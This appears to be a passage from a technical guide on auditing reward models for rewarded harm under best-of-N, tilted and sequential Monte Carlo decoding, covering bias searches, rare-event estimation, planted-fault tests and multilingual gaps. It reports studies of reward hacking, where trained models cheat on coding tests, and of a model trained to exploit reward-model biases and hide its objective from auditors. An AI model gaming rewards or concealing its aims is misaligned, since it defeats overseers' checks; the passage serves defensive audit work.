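The researchers tested the method with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. In best-of-N, average cost just met the limit at their chosen λ and exceeded it at smaller values. On 1,024 test prompts, public reward and cost models from the Beaver family scored the Llama results as a good balance of helpfulness and safety, and best-of-N without the penalty as highly harmful. But GPT-4o-mini's safety ratings for best-of-N barely changed whether λ was zero, the chosen value or much higher.

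The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and safety into one impression. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. This may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o-mini's safety ratings did improve with λ when a different decoder used the penalty. Another possibility is that the Beaver cost model agrees with the decoder's cost model because the two learned similar ideas of harm. The decoder's cost model was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset closely related to the Beaver models. Until people or a more independent judge confirm the improvement, the evidence that a separate cost reduces harm in best-of-N remains mixed.

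A limit on average cost can also hide rare but severe harm, because many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones. The auditor should therefore rank the samples by the new score and forecast the harm rate again, using the harm judge's labels instead of the cost model's.

The auditor can use the same samples to compare all these remedies, but should not use them for the final forecast. Among dozens of combinations of reward model, N, β and λ, the lowest forecast is probably low partly by chance. Once the developer has chosen a setting, the auditor should draw new outputs, have the harm judge label them and forecast the harm rate for that setting alone.

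## Searching for rewarded harm that sampling misses

Ordinary sampling finds only what the base model produces fairly often. An auditor who draws 30,000 samples for a prompt is more likely than not to miss a harmful cluster rarer than about 1 in 43,000. A directed search uses the rewards, the harm judge or the reward model's internal activations to look for such clusters.

### When the search is worth its cost

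For best-of-N, the auditor can often skip the search, because a cluster of outputs with probability p per sample is returned at most N·p of the time. At N = 16, a cluster that makes up 1 in 43,000 samples accounts for less than 0.04% of returned outputs.

Tilting can amplify a rare cluster far more. If a cluster's reward exceeds that of the safe outputs by Δ, it makes up a small share h of the tilted outputs when its base probability is about

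p = h · exp(−Δ/β)

At β = 0.5, a cluster with a lead of 3 reaches 1% of outputs if its base probability is about 1 in 40,000. There is a roughly even chance of finding such a cluster in 30,000 draws. A cluster with a lead of 8 reaches 1% of outputs even if its base probability is only 1 in 900 million.

A directed search makes the most sense when β is small compared with the spread of the rewards, when the decoder steers unfinished text, or when a single harmful output could do serious damage. It also makes sense if the developer plans to reuse the reward model with other base models.

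### Having a language model propose rewarded traits

Wang and colleagues' automated search looks for traits that a person could describe in a sentence. It starts from a definition of bias that considers a trait A, such as an invented quotation, and many pairs of responses that differ only in whether they have A.

- R(A) is the average reward with the trait minus the average reward without it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with the trait, counting ties as half.

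The trait is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The researchers' judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed general quality. An auditor looking for harm can use the harm judge instead and search for traits that raise both the reward and the harm rate.

For each of 20 topics, the researchers sampled responses from six open language models and scored them. They then reversed the scores, so that another language model would look for flaws in the responses that had earned the highest rewards. They showed this model the responses in order of reversed score and asked how those at the top differed from those at the bottom. The researchers tested each proposed trait by rewriting responses to include it, kept the traits with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A), asked for variations on them, and repeated the process. The final candidates had to pass again on new prompts with three different rewriting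 models.

The repeated rounds can find traits that the first round misses. One line of proposals began with minor spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. A variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. The last, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced text in only 3% of pairs.

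The researchers searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that scored 96.7% on RewardBench 2's safety section and lowered the decoder's harm rate in *Safety Hacking*. They found 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. One candidate led them to test more broadly how the reward model scores plausible but false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the response with the added details in only 16% of pairs. At β = 0.5, a reward increase of 2.5 multiplies a response's odds by about 150.

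Some preferences appeared only on certain topics. For example, the reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. An auditor should therefore run the search separately for each category of harm. R(A) is also an average, so it can hide a large effect that occurs in few pairs. A trait that adds 3 points in 2% of pairs and nothing in the rest has an R(A) of only 0.06.

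He and colleagues use human preferences in place of the judge. They keep a proposed explanation only if the reward model ranks the pair differently from people and the explanation passes their two-way editing test. They start from 50 pairs for each reward model. A fault that affects 1% of pairs would be absent from 61% of samples that size.

### Testing the search on planted biases

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their search could find biases they had planted. They chose three traits that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. One copy of an ordinary reward model gave a bonus for the trait, and a second copy, standing in for the judge, gave a penalty. They added random noise to both and recorded how often the first step of the search proposed the planted trait.

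It could do so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The share of sampled responses with the trait mattered more. Detection worked best when the trait was neither very common nor very rare. The first step could not propose a trait that was missing from every sample.

The test does not give a single recall rate. With ten trials per condition, even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The test also left out the later rounds, which may reach rarer traits by varying common ones. The planted traits were stylistic. The first step would probably fail on a harmful cluster that makes up 0.2% of outputs.

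An auditor can plant a more relevant fault by adding 3 points to the reward whenever the harm judge flags a chosen category. A colleague who doesn't know the category then runs the whole search. Repeating this with several categories, some common and some rare, shows what the search is likely to find.

### Summarising a reward model in a rubric

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole. Their method, ARGO, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write grading rubrics. A rubric scores highly if a judge following it reproduces the reward model's preferences.

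They applied it to two of the company's own reward models, one that learned from people similar to ChatGPT's users and one that learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The published excerpt of the expert rubric includes a category for safety and ethics, which covers refusing unsafe requests. The excerpt for general users has eight categories, none of them about safety. It includes a preference for usable content, even with minor inaccuracies, and a note that the reward model may penalise "over-caution". This fits the dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes.

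The missing category does not prove that the general users' reward model ignores harm. The excerpts are partial, and the two groups differed in their prompts as well as their preferences. The general users' rubrics also agreed with the reward model on only about 76% of new pairs. If 1% of the pairs involve harm, a rubric that omits harm loses at most one percentage point of agreement, so training barely penalizes the omission. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric per domain can be too coarse, so an auditor could fit a separate rubric to dangerous requests alone.

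### Guiding generation towards wrongly scored text

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for individual texts instead of traits. Their method, REFORM, counts a text as a failure only if it clearly belongs to the preferred or the rejected class and the reward model scores it as if it belonged to the other. For example, a bad response qualifies if it outscores the good response to the same prompt.

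To meet the first condition, the researchers generate bad responses with a language model trained on reversed preferences. To meet the second, they use the reward model's scores to guide the text towards a high reward while keeping it fluent. For good responses, they guide a well-behaved language model towards low rewards.

REFORM found more good responses with low scores than random edits or rewrites based on chosen attributes did. It was only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores. Giving it a wider choice of words increased its coverage but made the text less readable.

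Bad responses that score too high matter more to a decoder than safe responses that score too low, because other safe responses can replace an underrated one unless most of them are underrated too. REFORM's clearest advantage is in finding underrated safe responses, which are the less dangerous kind of error.

The auditor also needs to label the results for harm, because the preferred response is not always safe. In one printed example, about stealing personal data, both original responses give harmful help. The preferred one scored 3.4 and the rejected one scored 2.8, while a misspelled variant found by REFORM scored 6.0.

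To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs that it ranked correctly with the most confidence, generated variants of both responses, and added correctly labelled pairs to the data, which enlarged the datasets by about 10%. After they retrained the model from scratch, its accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs each, both drops are within sampling error.

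On average, the retrained models handled padded, repetitive or misspelled responses better, but unusual capitalization slightly worse. Gemini rated the outputs they selected in best-of-16 sampling as slightly less harmful. The original reward models were weak, so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones. The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers continued training an existing reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

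### Scoring every one-token response

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided the gaps a guided search can leave by testing every single-token response to a prompt. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Ten open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

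Some names of identity groups were among the lowest-scoring tokens, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. The researchers compared the reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 Wikipedia topics with a ranking by visitors to a website, who chose between pairs of topics. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may have taught the models to avoid such terms even in harmless contexts. A decoder might then avoid mentioning these groups, a harm that a search for toxic outputs would miss.

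Scoring every possible response quickly becomes impossible as responses get longer. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token responses and more than 10^510 responses of 100 tokens. A word's score on its own is also a poor predictor of the score of a paragraph that contains it. For longer responses, the researchers used a gradient-based search that swaps tokens to raise the reward, but many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical. One, with a reward of 9.7, was a jumble of compliments and formatting marks.

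The variation between reward models is more relevant to full responses. Their rankings of the Wikipedia topics had an average pairwise rank correlation of only 0.55, so auditing one reward model is no substitute for auditing another. Exhaustive scoring could also help audit decoders that score unfinished text. Where the base model might either refuse or comply, the auditor could score every possible next token to see which openings the decoder would favour, though the researchers did not test this use. Christian and colleagues later used exhaustive token scoring to study value biases inherited from pretraining.

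### Looking for features inside the reward model

A search can also start from the reward model's activations. Shi and colleagues used SAFER's safety-related features to clean training data, but an auditor could also use such features to look for new faults. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation, so if the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder to rebuild that activation, then

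reward ≈ constant + sum over features of (feature's strength × its effect on the reward)

The auditor can list the features that raise the reward most and read the texts in which each is strongest. If one of these features is strong mainly in harmful texts, the reward model may have a fault, which the auditor can test for with contrastive pairs.

There is little evidence that this kind of search finds faults well. Wang and colleagues searched for undesirable features that raise the reward and had less success than with their main method, though they think the approach deserves further study.

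Such a search can still miss rewarded harm. It needs texts that contain the harm, because the auditor has no examples to read for a feature that never activates. The reward may also depend on the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Some faults, like the biases that Fein and colleagues could not correct by removing a single direction, may be spread over several features that each look harmless.

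### Estimating very small probabilities

The methods so far can find a fault, but they don't estimate how likely the base model is to produce it. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can do both. Zhao and colleagues define the distribution to sample from as

σ(y) = p(y) · φ(y) / Z

Here p is the base model, φ is any non-negative score of a complete output, and Z is the sum of p(y) · φ(y) over all outputs. If φ is 1 for harmful outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold and 0 for everything else, Z is the probability that the base model produces rewarded harm. If φ is instead exp(r/β) for harmful outputs and 0 for safe ones, Z is the numerator of the tilted harm rate.

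To estimate Z, the auditor samples from another distribution, q, that produces the target outputs more often, and weights each sample by p · φ / q. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. Suppose a harmful cluster has a probability of 1 in a million under the base model and 1 in 10 under q. A thousand draws from q would include about 100 outputs from the cluster, each with a weight of about 0.00001, so the average would be about 1 in a million. If the weights are equal, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 110 million draws for the same precision.

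The weights can vary enormously because small differences between p and q multiply over hundreds of tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem by resampling unfinished outputs, using the twist functions to help select which to keep. For this target, the ideal twist function gives the probability that the base model's continuation will be harmful and highly rewarded. A good twist function may be difficult to learn when the harm is so rare that there are no examples.

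The estimate gives a lower bound on the true probability, however poor the twist functions are. It is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it is more than 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the estimate is 1 in a million, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 1 in 20 million.

An upper bound is much harder to get. A search that never reaches the cluster returns an estimate near zero even if the cluster is fairly common, so the method can show that rewarded harm exists but not that it is absent. The upper bounds that Zhao and colleagues describe require an exact sample from the target distribution. For rewarded harm, the obvious way to get one is to sample from the base model until a suitable output appears, which is impractical when the harm is very rare.

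A search that relies on the harm judge's labels will also select for outputs that the judge wrongly labels harmful, so people should read the outputs it finds before anyone treats the estimate as a harm rate.

### Whether the decoder will reach the fault

A search may find harmful text that scores highly but that the base model would almost never produce, or it may find harmful text that the decoder will return. Both are faults in the reward model, but only the second makes the planned system return harm. The text's probability under the base model and the size of its reward lead together determine which kind the auditor has found. The table gives the share of returned outputs that would come from each of four hypothetical faults. The first is the cluster in the worked example.

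| Base probability | Reward lead over safe outputs | Best-of-100 | Tilting, β = 1 | Tilting, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3 | 18% | 3.9% | 45% |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| 1 in a million | 8 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10^−30 | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The last row could describe a garbled string found by a gradient-based search. The string has the largest reward lead, but tilting would make it as likely as the safe outputs only if β fell to about 0.14.

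The auditor needs the probability of the whole cluster, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable, whether it is safe or harmful. If the base model gives each token a probability of 60%, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10^−44. To estimate the cluster's probability, the auditor can calculate the probability of a distinctive opening, sample many continuations from it, and have the harm judge label them. If the opening has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 40% of the continuations are harmful and highly rewarded, the cluster's probability is at least about 4 in a million, since other openings may lead to similar text.

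Wang and colleagues measured how often their 17 candidate traits appeared in ordinary responses from the six language models. The table shows five of these traits, some of which may not have passed the final significance test.

| Candidate trait | Topic | Share of sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 0.0% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.6% |
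| Mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behaviour | 5.5% |
| Claim to have searched and found something | Made-up events | 14.8% |
| Praise for the user's vigilance | Conspiracy theories | 33.1% |

If the reward model favours the last trait, best-of-N will have many responses with that trait to select from, but it will almost never have one with triple spacing. These figures come from a mixture of other base models, so the auditor should repeat the count with the planned one.

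A decoder that steers unfinished text can reach much rarer outputs than best-of-N can. Suppose a harmful answer depends on five successive choices, each with a probability of 1% under the base model. Its probability is 1 in 10 billion, so best-of-100 would return it at most once in 100 million attempts. A sequential Monte Carlo decoder with 100 partial outputs has a 63% chance of making the first choice in at least one of them. If the reward model scores that beginning highly enough, resampling replaces the other partial outputs with copies of it, and all 100 then have a chance to make the second choice. The probability of making all five choices this way is about 10%.

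### Faults the decoder will not reach

Text that exposes a fault in the reward model may be improbable today, but a new base model, a higher sampling temperature, or a user who includes similar text in the prompt and asks for more can make it more likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model trained with the reward model may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text those biases favor is too different from what it normally writes. They still consider the biases useful to know about, since it is hard to predict whether or when a model will learn them in training.

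Pathmanathan and Huang point out that best-of-N and the usual training methods keep outputs close to those of the base model, which limits the effect of strange high-scoring text. That protection disappears if a developer also uses the reward model to rank content written by other people. Someone who wants a harmful post to rank highly can then search for wording that raises its score, even if a language model would rarely write it.

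The auditor should therefore report unreachable faults separately instead of dropping them. Each entry should give the category of harm, the reward lead, the estimated probability, and the base model and sampling settings used for that estimate. If the developer later changes the base model, the auditor can re-estimate each fault's probability without repeating the search.

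## What a passed audit does not establish

A passed audit means a set of tests found no serious fault in one reward model, used with one decoder, one base model and one range of prompts. The result may not hold if any of these changes, and the tests may have missed a fault.

A developer can go beyond what the auditor tested just by raising N. If the auditor draws 30,000 outputs for a prompt and the decoder later draws N more, the chance that the output the decoder selects has a higher reward than any the auditor saw is N/(N + 30,000). That is 0.3% for best-of-100 and 77% for best-of-100,000. Good average accuracy is weak evidence about those untested scores, because best-of-N can return a harmful output almost every time even when the average error is tiny. The simplest protection is to fix the largest permitted N, or the smallest β, in the decoder's software.

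### Scores for unfinished text

Sequential Monte Carlo and token-level guidance (which uses the reward to adjust the probability of each next token) both score partial outputs, but most reward models were trained only on complete responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models in the standard way on general preference data, then tested them on held-out pairs, using either the whole responses or only the first half of each. Guessing would pick the preferred response 50% of the time.

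| Starting model | Accuracy on whole responses | Accuracy on first halves | First halves, after modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The standard models had low accuracy on first halves partly because they missed information about which response was better. The modified models did much better on the same halves, so the information was there. The modified training penalises partial scores that differ from the final score, as well as jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. It barely changed accuracy on whole responses.

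*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness on HH-RLHF. Reward models scored the beginning of the preferred response higher in only 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

More encouragingly, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that the correlation between partial and final rewards rose from 0.51 after one block of text to 0.97 after three. That test used 50 prompts and one small reward model, and part of the correlation may arise because some prompts earn higher rewards throughout. Where the text is cut also matters. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a cut in the middle of a word can lower the score of the better response. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut the text where the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain,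 which often marks the start of a new idea. On HH-RLHF, this kept accuracy close to that for full responses.

### Safe until the last sentence

Cutting a response at better points does not help when the harmful part has not been written yet. Suppose a user asks how to treat a child's fever, and the base model starts with a detailed opening half the time and a brief one the other half. The detailed opening explains the causes and warning signs, but 90% of its continuations end by recommending an unsafe dose. The brief opening always leads to safe advice to ask a pharmacist.

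| Opening | Score of the opening alone | Final reward, safe ending | Final reward, harmful ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2.5 | 3 | −5 |
| Brief | 0.5 | 1 | never occurs |

This reward model scores every complete harmful response below every complete safe one, so it would pass every test on whole responses. Best-of-10 sampling returns a harmful response only if all ten draws are harmful, which happens 0.45¹⁰, or 0.03%, of the time. Suppose instead that a decoder draws ten openings, keeps the highest-scoring one, then draws ten endings for it and keeps the best. It almost always chooses the detailed opening, and all ten endings are then harmful 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time.

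If the decoder commits to a beginning and returns one random continuation, the ideal score for that beginning is the average final reward over its continuations, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). That average is −4.2 for the detailed opening and 1 for the brief one. Learned reward models generally can't guarantee that a discarded beginning was worse than the one kept. Training on partial text may not solve this. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proves that one method trained this way can score a beginning that leads to the best response lower than one that doesn't. The average also depends on which model writes the continuation, as Nikulkov notes, so partial scores that suit one base model may mislead with another.

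An auditor can test for this by cutting outputs where the decoder would, sampling perhaps 50 continuations of each beginning from the base model, and comparing the reward model's score for the beginning with the continuations' average final reward and harm rate. The auditor should report high-scoring beginnings that often lead to harm, then run the actual decoder and label its outputs for harm. If the harm rate is too high, the developer can retrain the reward model on partial text, which requires a new audit, or switch to best-of-N.

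A reward model may miss harm that appears late in a response, even when it scores the complete response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response did about as well on RewardBench as those trained on full responses. Much of what a reward model learns may therefore come from the opening. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' performance varied with the position of an error and the length of the response. Contrastive pairs should therefore include harmful passages at the beginning, middle and end of long answers.

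### Searches that adapt

Best-of-N can multiply the probability of a rare harm by at most N, but this limit holds only because it draws complete outputs independently. If a decoder instead picks the best of N candidates for each of K successive blocks, each choice can multiply the probability by up to N, so the overall limit is N^K. With 16 candidates for each of five blocks, the limit is 16⁵, or about a million, which is too loose to constrain the probability of a harm that starts at 1 in 100,000.

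Guarantees for harm penalties weaken in the same way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes its limit on average cost as applying to methods that sample complete responses, while the same penalty is only a heuristic in token-level guidance.

A search for high-reward answers can also build on those it has already found. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models against fixed reward models. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of coding answers that cheated on the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. The researchers had also trained a separate model to find exploits. When they retrained the reward model on those exploits and repeated the experiment, the rate was still 32.3%. Using a classifier to monitor the reward model's activations and reduce suspicious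 rewards lowered it to 18.4%.

These experiments changed the language model's weights and did not measure harmful content, so the rates do not apply to a decoder. But the experiments show that repairing the known exploits can leave many others that another search can find. So after a repair, the auditor should run a new search as well as retest the old faults.

### Other languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared reward models' scores for the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations from *M-RewardBench* (2024). The models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. On safety prompts, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the researchers accepted every response that scored above a single threshold, 23% of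 the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did.

Adding the same amount to every candidate's reward does not affect best-of-N or tilting. The shift matters if the product also rejects responses below a fixed score, or if the base model answers one prompt in several languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language only partly solves this. In an experiment with prompts that mixed English and Hindi, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

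The ranking itself fails in some languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Skywork model on safety pairs translated into four Indian languages.

| Language | Share of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Odia | 37% |
| Bodo | 46% |
| Manipuri | 52% |
| Santali | 56% |

These pairs differ from those in the 23-language study, and the preferred response in this dataset is not always harmless, so the figures are only approximate harm preference rates. Still, a reward model that does no better than chance offers little protection. Adding well-chosen examples to the prompt reduced the Santali figure to 32%. Newer reward models may do better. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperformed older models across 23 non-English languages, although *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*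 (2025) found that model's scores inconsistent between most languages.

The base model's behaviour can change with language too. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one of two open models refused 94% of harmful requests in English and 74% in Turkish. If every non-refusal counts as harmful, the odds of harm are 5.5 times higher in Turkish. The odds formula implies that they would still be 5.5 times higher after tilting, even if the reward model worked equally well in both languages.

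The harm judge also needs testing in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that language-model judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

### New prompts, longer conversations and new models

If only the mix of familiar prompts changes, the auditor can recompute the overall harm rate without new samples by multiplying the harm rate for each kind of prompt by its new share of use and adding the results. If one kind of prompt leads to harm 10% of the time and grows from 1% to 3% of use, its contribution to the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. A new kind of prompt does require new samples, because the old ones contain no information about it.

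Results from single questions may not carry over to long conversations. *LongRM* (2025) introduces a benchmark that reports reward-model accuracy separately for different context lengths. An auditor can test for harmful preferences in the same way, by placing the same contrastive pair after conversations of increasing length. Ordinary tests of any length can still miss a preference tied to a rare trigger, because the trigger may never appear in them.

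Replacing the base model can change the harm rate more than adding a language does. On the English prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), average safety scores ranged from 0.20 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Including prompts in three other languages lowered the scores of the 12 models that scored below 1.00 by an average of 0.03. A new base model may also write in a style that the reward model favours, as Fein and colleagues found for some language models. A forecast made for the old base model can therefore be wrong about both the base odds of harm and the effect of tilting.

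Further training of the reward model invalidates even more, since a small set of narrow examples can reverse its preferences across many subjects.

### Measuring the audit's own sensitivity

The audit may also miss a fault even when nothing has changed. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty reward models it detects. To measure this, a colleague prepares copies of a reward model, plants a known fault in some of them, and gives them all to the auditor in random order. The colleague should also retrain the clean copies, on harmless data, so that the auditor cannot identify the faulty ones merely from signs of retraining. The auditor then runs the full procedure on every copy without knowing which are faulty.

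Suppose 20% of reward models have a serious fault, and the audit finds 70% of such faults without false alarms. Among 1,000 reward models, 200 are faulty. The audit finds 140 of these and misses 60. All 800 sound models pass, so 860 models pass in total, and the chance that a passed model is faulty is 60/860, or 7%. In general,

chance of a fault after passing = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of models with a fault and s is the sensitivity. The audit has cut the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 7%.

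| Share of models with a fault | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 9% |

False alarms affect these figures only slightly. If the audit wrongly failed 10% of sound models, the 7% would rise to 7.7%, though developers would waste time investigating those models.

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how many reward models have serious faults. The audit's sensitivity is also uncertain. If the audit finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Across that interval, still assuming 20%, the chance that a passed model is faulty could range from about 3.5% to 11.5%.

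### Why planted faults may be easier to find

People tend to plant faults they can describe in a sentence, and auditors tend to search for the same kind. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists invented reward-model biases from an earlier auditing exercise, such as favouring German responses that ask for a tip. Natural faults may be much less distinct. They may depend on several features at once, or appear in only a small share of outputs.

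Planting a fault can also leave traces. *Diff Mining* reports that comparing the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was meant to teach it. An auditor with the original model could find a planted fault this way, but not a fault that was present from the start, because both models would have it.

An audit's measured sensitivity can depend greatly on how the bias was planted. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated a language model that another team had trained to exploit invented reward-model biases and conceal that it was doing so. One audit method had the model write the user's side of a conversation. In the original study, 1.2% of these samples revealed information about the biases, so 100 samples would have a 70% chance of including at least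 one that did. In the replication, the rate was close to zero after the model had learned to conceal its objective.

The tests involved a language model, but the same problem could affect audits of reward models. An auditor who put the risk of a fault at 20% before the audit, and measured a sensitivity of 70% on one set of planted faults, would report a remaining risk of 7% after a pass. If the method had no sensitivity to natural faults, the risk would still be 20%.

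The auditor should use several methods to plant faults of different strengths and frequencies, and report the audit's sensitivity to each kind. Some faults could come from real preference data, such as the Arena votes that favoured unsafe answers. The test set should also include released reward models with known natural faults, such as UltraRM-13B, which preferred the unsafe response in most of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's safety pairs. Even results on these models may overstate the audit's sensitivity, because someone has already found their faults.

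### When to repeat the tests

Some changes require only a new calculation, while others require almost the whole audit.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Larger N or smaller β | The forecast, with new draws if the old sample is too small, and the search for rare harm |
| Decoder that scores unfinished text | Tests of partial scores, followed by a run of the decoder with labelled outputs |
| Different mixture of familiar prompts | The weighted average of the harm rates |
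| New kind of request or longer conversations | Contrastive pairs, sampling and the forecast for those inputs, and a check of the harm judge |
| New language | Contrastive pairs, sampling and the forecast in that language, and a check of the harm judge |
| New base model, system prompt or sampling settings | Sampling, clustering and the forecast, and the estimated probability of faults that were previously out of reach |
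| New safety filter or harm penalty | The forecast, using the filter's decisions or the new scores |
| Retrained reward model | All tests, including a review of the new training data |
| New definition of harm | Labels and every result that depends on them; the old outputs and rewards remain usable |

The developer should also have people label a random sample of the deployed system's outputs at regular intervals, since the prompts may change without anyone deciding to change them. If a sample of 500 contains no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.6%. A sample of that size can reveal a large increase in harm but not a small one.

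### What the audit report must state

Another person can judge the audit only if the report gives enough detail to repeat its main steps. It should state:

- the exact versions of the reward model, base model and any safety filter, with the system prompt, sampling settings, length limit, decoder, N and β;
- the definition of harm, the harm judge, and the judge's error rates, including those for high-reward outputs;
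- the source of the prompts, the number of draws for each, and the rarest cluster that so many draws would probably reveal;
- the harm preference rate, over-refusal rate and forecast harm rate, by category and language, with intervals and the worst individual prompts;
- every search the auditor tried, including those that found nothing, and any faults that the present decoder is unlikely to reach;
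- the number and kinds of planted faults, how many the audit found, and how many false alarms it raised;
- which training data the auditor could inspect, who paid for the audit, and whether the final forecast used fresh samples;
- the highest harm rate the developer had agreed to accept, and when the developer set it;
- the inputs and uses that nobody tested, and the changes that would require a new audit.

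The auditor should keep the prompts, outputs, rewards and labels so that a reviewer can recalculate the results. The public report can describe harmful outputs by category, with the full texts available only to reviewers who need them to check the labels.
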